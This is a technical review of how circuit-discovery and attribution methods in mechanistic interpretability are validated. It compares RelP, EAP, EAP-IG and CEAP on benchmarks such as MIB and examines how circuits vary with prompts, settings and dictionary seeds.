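*RelP* compares scores with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the counterfactual swaps the two names. The comparison covers the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers in eight models. The next table gives the Pearson correlation with the patched effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. A correlation of 1 means that the scores, plotted against the patched effects, lie on a rising straight line.

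| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
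| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

The best-known result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. For attribution of attention outputs, RelP changes the correlation by at most 0.03 in six of the eight models, and in GPT-2 small it does slightly worse than attribution patching. Those six models had less room for improvement because attribution patching already reached at least 0.87.

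In this experiment, the researchers froze the normalisation denominators and activation gates but not the attention weights, so frozen attention can't explain the small gains. The results also don't show how well scores from a fully linearised model, with attention frozen too, match activation patching. The researchers used the half rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma2, which have gated MLPs, so the GPT-2 results don't test it.

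The frozen activation gates probably account for much of the improvement on the residual stream, since Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalisation alone didn't help there. This is only a guess, because *RelP* doesn't test the rules one at a time.

RelP did worst on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where its scores account for only 30% to 39% of the variance in patched effects. It may therefore be unreliable on models of this size or larger.

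### What a correlation can hide

A Pearson correlation depends heavily on the largest effects. Suppose five components have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. A method that gets the first four right but estimates the last as 2 has a correlation of only 0.12. Correcting that estimate raises the correlation to 1. In GPT-2 large, the first MLP may have affected the correlations in a similar way. Attribution patching was unreliable for that component, and RelP was much closer to the patched effect.

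A high correlation can also hide errors. If the true effects are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10, and the estimates are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 10, the correlation is 0.999, although the order of the first four is reversed. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were half the true effect.

A plot of the scores against the patched effects is worth including, along with the slope and a rank correlation. The sample should include components with scores near zero. Otherwise the check will miss the false negatives that do the most damage when the scores are used as a filter.

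Even perfect agreement wouldn't show whether the top components can carry out the behaviour together.

### Ablating the circuit and its complement

Faithfulness and completeness test the selected components as a group. Arora and colleagues measured both for subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they computed scores from 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring components as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. They ablated components by replacing their activations with their average values.

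With RelP scores, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP only one. RelP also did better than integrated gradients when the researchers computed the scores without counterfactual prompts, and when they set ablated neurons to zero instead of to their averages.

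The advantage is less clear for sparse autoencoder features. In Llama, RelP helped slightly for features of MLP outputs but not for features of the residual stream. *RelP* reports a similar pattern for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where the method's neuron circuits were more faithful than those from ten-step integrated gradients, but its feature circuits were only about as faithful.

In that experiment, about 100 features explained most of the behaviour, but explaining even half of it with neurons took roughly 1,500. The difference from Llama's 200 neurons probably comes from how "neuron" is defined. Earlier work often used the entries of an MLP's output vector, while Arora and colleagues use the activations inside the MLP, before the second matrix. They found that this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

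The 200 neurons don't do the task alone, because the experiment ablates only MLP neurons and leaves every attention head in place. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average also has no effect if the neuron is equally active on every prompt, so the circuit could omit a neuron that is essential for producing any verb at all. Following earlier work, the Pythia experiment also leaves the first third of the layers out of the test. Components there often respond to particular words, which may not appear in both the training and the test prompts.

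Faithfulness and completeness can both be perfect even when the circuit is missing important parts. Suppose a circuit contributes 4 to the logit difference, and two components outside it contribute +1 and −1. The full model and the circuit alone both have a logit difference of 4, so faithfulness is 1. Without the circuit, the two remaining components cancel, so completeness is 0, which is also a perfect score. To detect opposing components, a researcher has to patch them individually.

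### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A single circuit size can favour one method over another. To avoid this, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. With $f(C_k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, they define two measures:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk .$$

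The test replaces everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations in the original model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuit contains the components that help the model give the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuit behaves like the full model, including the model's weaknesses. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC.

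Arora and colleagues report CMD for Llama 3.1. Their table supports a weaker claim than their main text, which states that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
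| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP and plain EAP both average 0.08. Averaging the rounded entries gives 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for EAP, so if anything EAP is slightly ahead. RelP ties for first on IOI and arithmetic and wins outright only on the hard ARC questions. EAP is better on the other two tasks.

The comparison also favours RelP somewhat. Arora and colleagues put RelP's gradient into both EAP and EAP-IG, and report only the "best-performing RelP variant". Picking the better of two noisy results improves the score on average even if the variants are equally good. The RelP figures are averages over three random seeds, but the table doesn't show how much they varied. The gap on multiple choice is 0.02, and the benchmark's test sets for this task have only 50 questions each.

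### Why a large gain in correlation brings little on the benchmark

A circuit depends on which components score highest, not on the exact scores. In the example with true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, estimating the largest effect as 2 ruined the correlation, but the four highest-scoring components are still the four with the largest true effects. An error like this only matters if the circuit is small enough to leave out the underestimated component.

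The benchmark gives small circuits very little weight. It computes the integral with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines. Half of the range of integration lies between the circuit with 50% of the edges and the full model, while circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer together have about 3.4% of the weight. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 2% and perfect faithfulness from 5% would get a CMD of 0.034, better than any average in the table. The scores for random edges confirm this reading, since circuits with zero faithfulness at every size short of the full model would get 0.75.

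By contrast, the subject-verb experiment uses a very small circuit. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, so 200 neurons are at most 0.04% of the total. A more accurate gradient can help more when the circuit has to be this small.

The components differ too. The benchmark's edges connect whole MLPs and attention heads. Llama has 32 heads but only one MLP in each layer, so most edges start and end at heads. In most of the models, RelP's improvement over attribution patching was smallest for the outputs of attention layers.

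Approximating the effects of single edges more accurately doesn't guarantee a better circuit either, since even the exact effects can give a worse one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from a competition on the benchmark's private test set, including some for exact activation patching of edges. In GPT-2 small, exact patching does better than EAP-IG on IOI, with a CPR of 2.30 against 1.85. But in Qwen-2.5 0.5B it does worse on both IOI (1.21 against 1.63) and multiple choice (0.85 against 1.16).

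CMD may also be the wrong measure for detecting RelP's advantage. On IOI in Llama, EAP and EAP-IG both have a CMD of 0.01, but their CPRs are 0.85 and 2.08. For the same circuits, CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD, so the two measures must have been computed on different circuits. This is probably because the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score for CMD and by signed score for CPR. Getting signs right would then matter only for CPR. Arora and colleagues report only CMD, so RelP might still separate helpful edges from harmful ones better than EAP does.

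### Newer results on the benchmark

The competition entries suggest that combining scores can help more than refining any one of them. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a slower method that learns which edges to remove. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, while CMD stayed at 0.03. Another team recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled training data, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores. The resulting circuits had a CMD on IOI between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models.

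Arad and colleagues describe all the submissions as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, but their table contains clear exceptions. The submission that discarded unstable edges has a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third method, which scores whole paths from input to output, does very well on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) and very badly in Qwen (0.57). Even within this benchmark, results on one model and task do not reliably predict results on another.

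The table also shows that scores do worse when tested with an intervention they weren't designed to predict. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scores have a CMD of 0.29 when computed from average activations and 0.03 when computed from counterfactual activations, which the test also uses. A researcher should therefore use the same kind of ablation to compute the scores and to test the circuit.

For one model, the benchmark can directly test whether a method finds the right edges, because Mueller and colleagues trained the network to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance. They measured how often an edge from this circuit scores higher than an edge outside it, which would happen about half of the time with random scores. The circuit's edge scored higher 73% of the time with EAP, 71% with EAP-IG with blended inputs, and 81% with EAP-IG with blended activations. So high faithfulness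 elsewhere on the benchmark doesn't mean that a method finds exactly the edges a model uses.

### Perturbing neurons and features

To learn what each part of a circuit does, which ablation tests don't show, researchers change one component or a small group and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Arora and colleagues tested the circuit that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They sorted 23 of its neurons into six groups by apparent role, then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

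These tests use the original neurons, so the result applies directly to the original network. Testing transcoder features takes more care because the researcher has to translate a change in a feature into a change in MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested their explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the attribution graph, one path computes the final digit and another computes the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size was still right but the last digit was wrong, as the graph predicts. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, though the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the particular wrong digits.

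Part of the agreement in such tests is automatic. Suppose the graph has a path from feature A to B to C, and a researcher writes A's changed contribution into the residual stream while keeping attention weights fixed. The input to B then changes by the amount the edge from A to B predicts, because B's activation is defined as a fixed function of the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of such direct effects are almost guaranteed to succeed. The test is more informative about C and the output, because whether they also change depends on how the original MLPs respond.

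The researchers also made choices that increase the chance of seeing an effect. They often set features to the negative of their original activation instead of zero, and sometimes to −5 times the original. In the case studies, they usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for exploring a mechanism, but a stricter test would fix the multiplier and the layers in advance.

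Keeping attention weights fixed matches the graph's assumptions, but the test then doesn't run on the fully original network. It is best to repeat important interventions with the attention weights free to change.

### How agreement changes with depth and size

In the experiment described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time. A feature's total influence and its direct edges each predicted its effect on the output better than its activation alone did. They obtained the rank correlation of 0.72 for pairs of features by removing a feature over a range of three layers. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

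Their comparison of the original network with the local replacement model is a harder test. The researchers added random directions or features' encoder vectors to the residual stream of both, or changed a feature in an earlier layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1-0.8^2=0.36$, even with the best possible scaling. So nearly all of the disagreement at this point is in the direction of the change, and the size of the change is about right.

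Over further layers, the changes diverged mainly in size, and transcoders with more features did worse, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Per-layer transcoders had similar errors in direction and a smaller squared error after one layer, but with the largest transcoders the squared error grew slightly faster over the following layers.

The squared error also depends on the size of the perturbation. Comparing cross-layer with per-layer transcoders required scaling each perturbation so that it changed the next layer by the same proportion. A good match for a small change therefore doesn't support predictions about setting a feature to −5 times its activation.

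These results are compatible with the high rank correlation, since scores can rank effects accurately even when their sizes are far off. Attribution graphs seem more useful for deciding which features to test than for predicting how much an intervention will affect the model, especially many layers later.

### How a transcoder can use the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) constructs a case where a transcoder imitates a network's outputs by a different mechanism. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on ordinary random data learns the same neurons. When Olah made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0, the transcoder learned a new feature that activates on this point and produces all three outputs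 at once. The original network has no such feature, but the transcoder learns it because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three.

A simplified version shows why the difference can't be detected from the outputs alone. Suppose only the new feature is active near the repeated point, with activation $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, and it adds this activation to each of the first three outputs.

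| First three inputs | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The transcoder reconstructs the repeated point with zero error, but attribution through the transcoder would credit every input with an effect on every output. In the original network, each input affects only its own output, so lowering a single input is enough to show that the attribution is wrong.

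In this toy model, Olah largely solved the problem by training the transcoder to match the original layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. Computing all the derivatives would be expensive, so the extra loss compares the two layers' responses along random directions $\mathbf v$:

$$\mathbb E_{\mathbf v}\,\big\|J_{\text{MLP}}\mathbf v-J_{\text{transcoder}}\mathbf v\big\|^2 .$$

Olah describes the work as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, some of the layer's derivatives relate to those other things. The same comparison can also test an existing transcoder, and a large mismatch on the prompts under study would be a reason to distrust its edges.

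Cross-layer transcoders can also replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. For example, a network might compute B from A and then C from B. A transcoder feature for A that writes to several layers can produce both B and C directly without changing the outputs. To detect this error, one has to overwrite B in the original network and see that C changes, although the graph has no edge from B to C.

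### Replicating a known mechanism

Testing on a real model with a well-understood mechanism is less artificial. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small that matched the model's top token 59% of the time. The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that raise the logits of years after the given one and lower those of earlier years.

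Goodfire, an interpretability company, built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and examined its most influential features on prompts with other starting years. Several looked relevant. In ordinary text, the strongest feature for the answer "18" was active just before later years in a series of dates, even when one of those years was in Roman numerals.

The details matched the known mechanism less well. That same feature mostly promoted years after 60, whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the war began in 90. Another feature was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of five.

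Some of these differences may come from selecting features on a single prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many. Goodfire suggests that using more prompts might remove some of the distracting features. But the features that respond to only a few years look like entries in a lookup table. A sparsity penalty could produce them even if the model itself uses a general comparison, much as it produced the extra feature in Olah's toy model.

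The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it measures what each feature contributes to the logits and doesn't intervene on the original network. A next step would be to suppress the feature that is active only for 11. If that feature reflects the model's own mechanism, suppressing it should make answers for 1711 worse without affecting answers for other years.

### Comparing with matched random sets

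Any sufficiently large intervention will damage a model, so an effect is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of the same intervention on other components. Suppose removing a circuit's top 20 features lowers the logit difference by 1.2. If removing 20 random features typically lowers it by 1.0, selecting features by their scores is only slightly better than selecting them at random.

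The random sets should have the same number of components as the circuit, from the same layers and token positions, with similar activations. Otherwise the comparison is too easy, since most components in a large model do almost nothing on a given task. The benchmark's random circuits have this problem. Their CMD of about 0.74 is almost what a circuit with no faithfulness would get, so beating them is weak evidence of a method's quality. Matching activations matters because strongly active features tend to have larger effects whatever their role.

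With 99 matched sets, a circuit would have the largest effect by chance only one time in 100. The comparison takes 99 extra ablations per prompt, which is feasible even when patching every component is not.

The comparison can also expose a failure that the other checks would miss. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, for example, Mao and colleagues found that the top ten features mattered no more than random ones. This doesn't prove that the features are irrelevant, because other parts of the model may compensate for their loss. Removing larger groups, or inserting the clean activations into a counterfactual run, can help show whether the mechanism is redundant or was misidentified.

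## How much a circuit changes with data, settings and dictionary seed

Two researchers can apply the same method to the same trained model and get different circuits because they may choose different prompts, estimate scores or combine them across prompts differently, or keep a different number of components. If they use transcoders or sparse autoencoders, the random initial weights of those dictionaries can also change the circuit.

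| Source of variation | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Sampled prompts | Draw new prompts from the same templates |
| Prompt wording | Use different templates for the same task |
| Estimator | Compare, for example, EAP and EAP-IG on the same prompts |
| Aggregation | Take the median of the same scores instead of the mean |
| Ablation type | Replace activations with averages instead of counterfactual values |
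| Circuit size | Move the cutoff along the same ranking |
| Dictionary seed | Retrain the transcoder or autoencoder from other random weights |

Using more prompts reduces only the variation in the first row. The others remain however large the dataset is.

Gradient methods have no random seed of their own. With the same model, prompts and settings, they return the same scores, apart from rounding. When a paper reports gradient scores over several seeds, the seed often just selects a new sample of prompts, so stable results across seeds say nothing about the other rows. (The seed used to train the language model is a separate matter.)

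### Jaccard similarity

Most studies compare circuits by their Jaccard similarity, which is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two circuits have four edges each and share three, their union has five edges, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. This is lower than the 75% of edges that each circuit shares with the other. Two 100-edge circuits with 80 edges in common have a similarity of only 0.67, and they need 89 shared edges to reach 0.8.

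Differences in circuit size also limit the Jaccard similarity. A 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit has a similarity of only 0.5 with it. Large circuits also overlap more by chance. For two random sets of $k$ edges out of $N$, the expected similarity is about $k/(2N-k)$. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, this is 0.003 for 200 edges but 0.18 for 10,000. Two random sets of 26 of the model's 144 heads would have a similarity of about 0.10. A Jaccard value therefore means little unless the circuit size and the kind of component are also reported.

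### New samples of prompts

An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports exact patching effects for individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the gradient approximation added noise.

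How much an edge's score varies across prompts determines how many prompts an attribution needs. The standard error of an average over $n$ prompts is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a relative error of 5%. If it is one and a half times the mean, the error is 15%, and reducing it to 5% takes 900 prompts. Even a small error can add or remove an edge whose score is near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit.

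The same study measured the effect on whole circuits with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing prompts from the existing dataset with replacement. The researchers ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets for each task. Across three tasks and three models, the average similarity between circuits was 0.56. Circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, and about as much in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B as in the base model.

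Newly generated datasets gave a higher similarity, 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. The researchers conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in the prompts' meaning or wording. This is strange because a bootstrap sample is supposed to behave like a fresh one. The paraphrase figure also leaves out subject-verb agreement, so the averages don't cover the same tasks. The figures are more useful as rough indications of stability than for comparison with each other.

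Even details irrelevant to the task can change a circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied only the names in IOI prompts and got different EAP circuits. The overlap fell as they kept more edges.

### What CEAP improves

A better estimator can reduce the sampling noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which scores edges by conductance instead of EAP-IG's average gradient. Conductance weights each step's gradient by how far the activation moves in that step.

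The paper supports this choice with a theorem about outputs that are sums of separate branches,

$$M=\sum_b f_b(y_b),$$

where $y_b$ is the activation on branch $b$. Suppose patching one branch changes the output more than patching another. A scoring method has "additive order preservation" if it always gives the first branch the larger absolute score. The theorem states that conductance has this property and that EAP-IG's scores, the IG-inputs of the earlier section, do not.

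The proof for conductance is short. In a sum of branches, the gradient with respect to $y_b$ depends on $y_b$ alone, so adding up gradient times movement along the path gives

$$\int f_b'(y_b)\,dy_b=f_b(y_b^{\text{end}})-f_b(y_b^{\text{start}}).$$

This is exactly the effect of patching the branch, so the ranking is correct.

One counterexample is enough for IG-inputs. In it, the input moves from 0 to 3 in three equal stages. The first branch's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in those stages, while the output's slope with respect to it is 1, 0 and 1. The activation rises most while the slope is zero, so this branch adds only 2/3 to the output. The second branch's activation rises by 1 in every stage with a constant slope of 1/3, so it adds 1.

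| | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Conductance | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| IG-inputs | 1.11 | 1.00 |

IG-inputs multiplies the first branch's total movement, 5/3, by its average slope, 2/3, and so ranks the wrong branch first. (The paper prints the two IG scores as 10/3 and 3, which leaves out a factor of 1/3 in both but doesn't change their order.)

The theorem does not cover interactions between branches. When the output was the product of two components, conductance gave each of them half of the patching effect. Ranking branches correctly also does not guarantee that the ranking is stable across samples, so the evidence for lower variance is experimental.

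Researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits, on three tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as or more than EAP-IG's, but were not consistently more faithful. The experiments used 200 steps between the prompts, while many people run EAP-IG with five or ten, so it is unclear how much of the gain remains at the usual settings.

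### Estimator, aggregation and ablation

Changing the settings can alter a circuit more than changing the data sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* compares seven configurations on the task of naming a later year, using the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The next table shows five of them. The reference is the most typical of the seven circuits, and the number of shared edges is calculated from the circuit sizes and similarities. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

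| Estimator | Aggregation | Ablation | Edges | Shared with reference | Jaccard | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs (reference) | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Sum | Counterfactual | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Median | Counterfactual | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | Sum | Counterfactual | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
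| EAP | Sum | Counterfactual | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 0.20 |

The drop to 0.086 comes from changing both the ablation type and the aggregation, and the table suggests that the aggregation caused most of it. Changing only the ablation type gave a smaller circuit whose edges are all in the reference. When the aggregation was also changed to the median, seven of the circuit's ten edges were not in the reference.

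All five circuits have nearly the same error, so this test gives no reason to prefer one. The IOI circuits have 3 to 12 edges and disagree with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that work.

The circuits also changed with the amount of noise when the researchers created counterfactuals by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings. The overlap between circuits was most erratic around a noise amplitude of 0.2.

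*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) examines whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. It studies IOI in GPT-2 small and varies the scoring method, ablation, counterfactual, evaluation metric, cutoff, prompt variant and prompt sample together, using options taken from published code. One of the seven scoring methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit.

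The average Jaccard similarity between these circuits was 0.14, and half of all pairs had a similarity of 0.04 or less. Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about which third of the layers it mainly lies in and how large it is. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common described a small circuit in the late layers.

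Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits with the same number of edges, the statements differed in 27.46% of pairs, compared with 42.30% for random circuits of matching size. Both figures measure differences in the statements, not in the edges.

They also combine results for circuits of very different sizes. About 53% of the same-size pairs compare 10-edge circuits, and another 36% compare 10,000-edge circuits, for which only one statement is possible.

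| Edges | Statements that differ, discovered circuits | Statements that differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits of 1,000 edges always lead to the same statement because they include every head and MLP. So the method does better than chance for small circuits, but the 27% average includes sizes at which its statements cannot change, and therefore understates how often they change at other sizes.

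Standardising any single setting left most of the disagreement in place. Fixing the evaluation metric helped most, lowering the overall disagreement from 73% to 59%. Fixing the prompt sample, which the study calls the seed, lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Removing a smaller source of variation barely changes the total while six larger ones remain, so this result does not show that sampling hardly matters. Measuring sampling noise requires holding everything else fixed.

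The study covers one model and one task. More than half of the surviving circuits come from a single evaluation metric, because most candidates failed on the other metrics. The exact percentages probably won't hold for other models.

### Prompt wording

A model can use different circuits for different sentence structures, and a better estimator can't remove that variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports circuits for 1,000 individual prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on IOI and the year task.

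For example, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, and their similarity was 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave correct verbs 12 percentage points more probability than incorrect ones. The circuit found for that prompt kept a margin of 7 points, but the first prompt's circuit gave incorrect verbs 22 points more probability than correct ones.

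Averaging a circuit over many templates can hide differences between the circuits for individual templates. Training a model with sparse weights doesn't seem to make these circuits more alike. In a test on closing quotation marks in code, circuits from different templates had an average similarity of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model of comparable quality.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make use of paraphrases in the scoring itself. Their spectral method needs no counterfactual prompts to compute scores. It takes gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations, and it

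1. computes the gradient for five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts and averages over the paraphrases;
2. collects the 100 averages for each layer's attention block and, separately, for its MLP;
3. uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of each block's gradients;
4. scores every attention head and MLP weight matrix.

The score of a unit $u$ in block $B$ is

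$$I(u)=\text{consistency}(B)\times\text{share}(u).$$

Consistency is close to 1 if the gradients for different prompts point in nearly the same direction, and close to 0 if their directions are unrelated. The share measures how much of the block's main directions lies in the unit's own weights, adjusted for the number of weights. The idea is that the part of the gradient due to the task recurs across paraphrases, while the part due to wording averages out.

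In GPT-2 small, the method did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG at finding heads that matter under patching, and sometimes better. To test its sensitivity to the number of paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues compared its ranking of heads on IOI with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. They used average precision, which is 1 if all 26 rank at the top and about 0.18 for a random order. Average precision stayed between 0.651 and 0.677 as the number of paraphrases went from 2 to 15.

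So the number of paraphrases makes little difference. Average precision can't show whether two separate sets of paraphrases would give the same heads, because two rankings can score equally well with different heads at the top. The method also ranks only 168 large units, so a stable result is easier to get than with 32,491 edges. If two templates use different circuits, averaging their gradients will give a mixture of the two.

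### Can different circuits do the same job?

Low overlap between circuits may be harmless if a model has several equivalent routes to an answer, since each run may find a different one.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The task was to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used ACDC, which tests edges by patching, so gradient error can't explain the differences.

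Repeating the search with new tokens of the same frequency gave circuits with similarities from 0.80 in the smallest model down to 0.39 in the largest. Circuits for different frequencies were only 0.01 to 0.03 less similar, so most of the apparent specialisation by frequency was ordinary variation between runs.

To test what the differences do, the researchers started from the edges common to all conditions and added those found for only one frequency range. The added edges improved accuracy on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on the range they came from. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. In small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, the tests found two separate mechanisms, so they can detect a real difference.

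This is good evidence that circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.4 can carry out the same computation, but it doesn't cover every kind of change to the prompts. Makou's team changed the tokens but kept the structure, whereas the two agreement prompts above had different structures, and the circuit from one reversed the answer on the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports that in models larger than 160 million parameters, circuits found with the gradient method EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

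Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that a task can have many almost unrelated circuits. They train a mask that switches edges on or off and penalise it for reusing edges from an earlier solution. In GPT-2 small, this gave two IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gave the right name every time with all other edges set to zero, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46.

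In another experiment, 20 runs without the penalty, each from a random starting mask, shared only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one run. This 0.30% overlap understates the agreement, because each circuit contained about 3% of the model's edges and a random edge would almost never appear in all 20. Intersecting many circuits left 11 edges that reached over 90% accuracy on their own. Removing a core of three edges from the IOI circuits already found lowered their average accuracy to 52%, about the level of guessing. New searches that excluded these edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

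Chen and colleagues found working circuits without the three edges in this core when they searched separately on prompts with each order of the two names. This again suggests that the model may process what looks like one task as several.

The trained masks may also misdescribe the model, because a search that can switch 32,491 edges on and off may assemble a subnetwork that solves the task in a way the intact model doesn't. Choosing the more likely of two names is also a lenient test, since three edges alone got 87% right. In a related method that also learns masks, the lowest similarity between IOI circuits rose from 0.06 to 0.34 when the training objective was to match the model's whole output distribution instead of only predicting the right name. Some of the variation between circuits therefore comes from a training objective that is too easy to satisfy.

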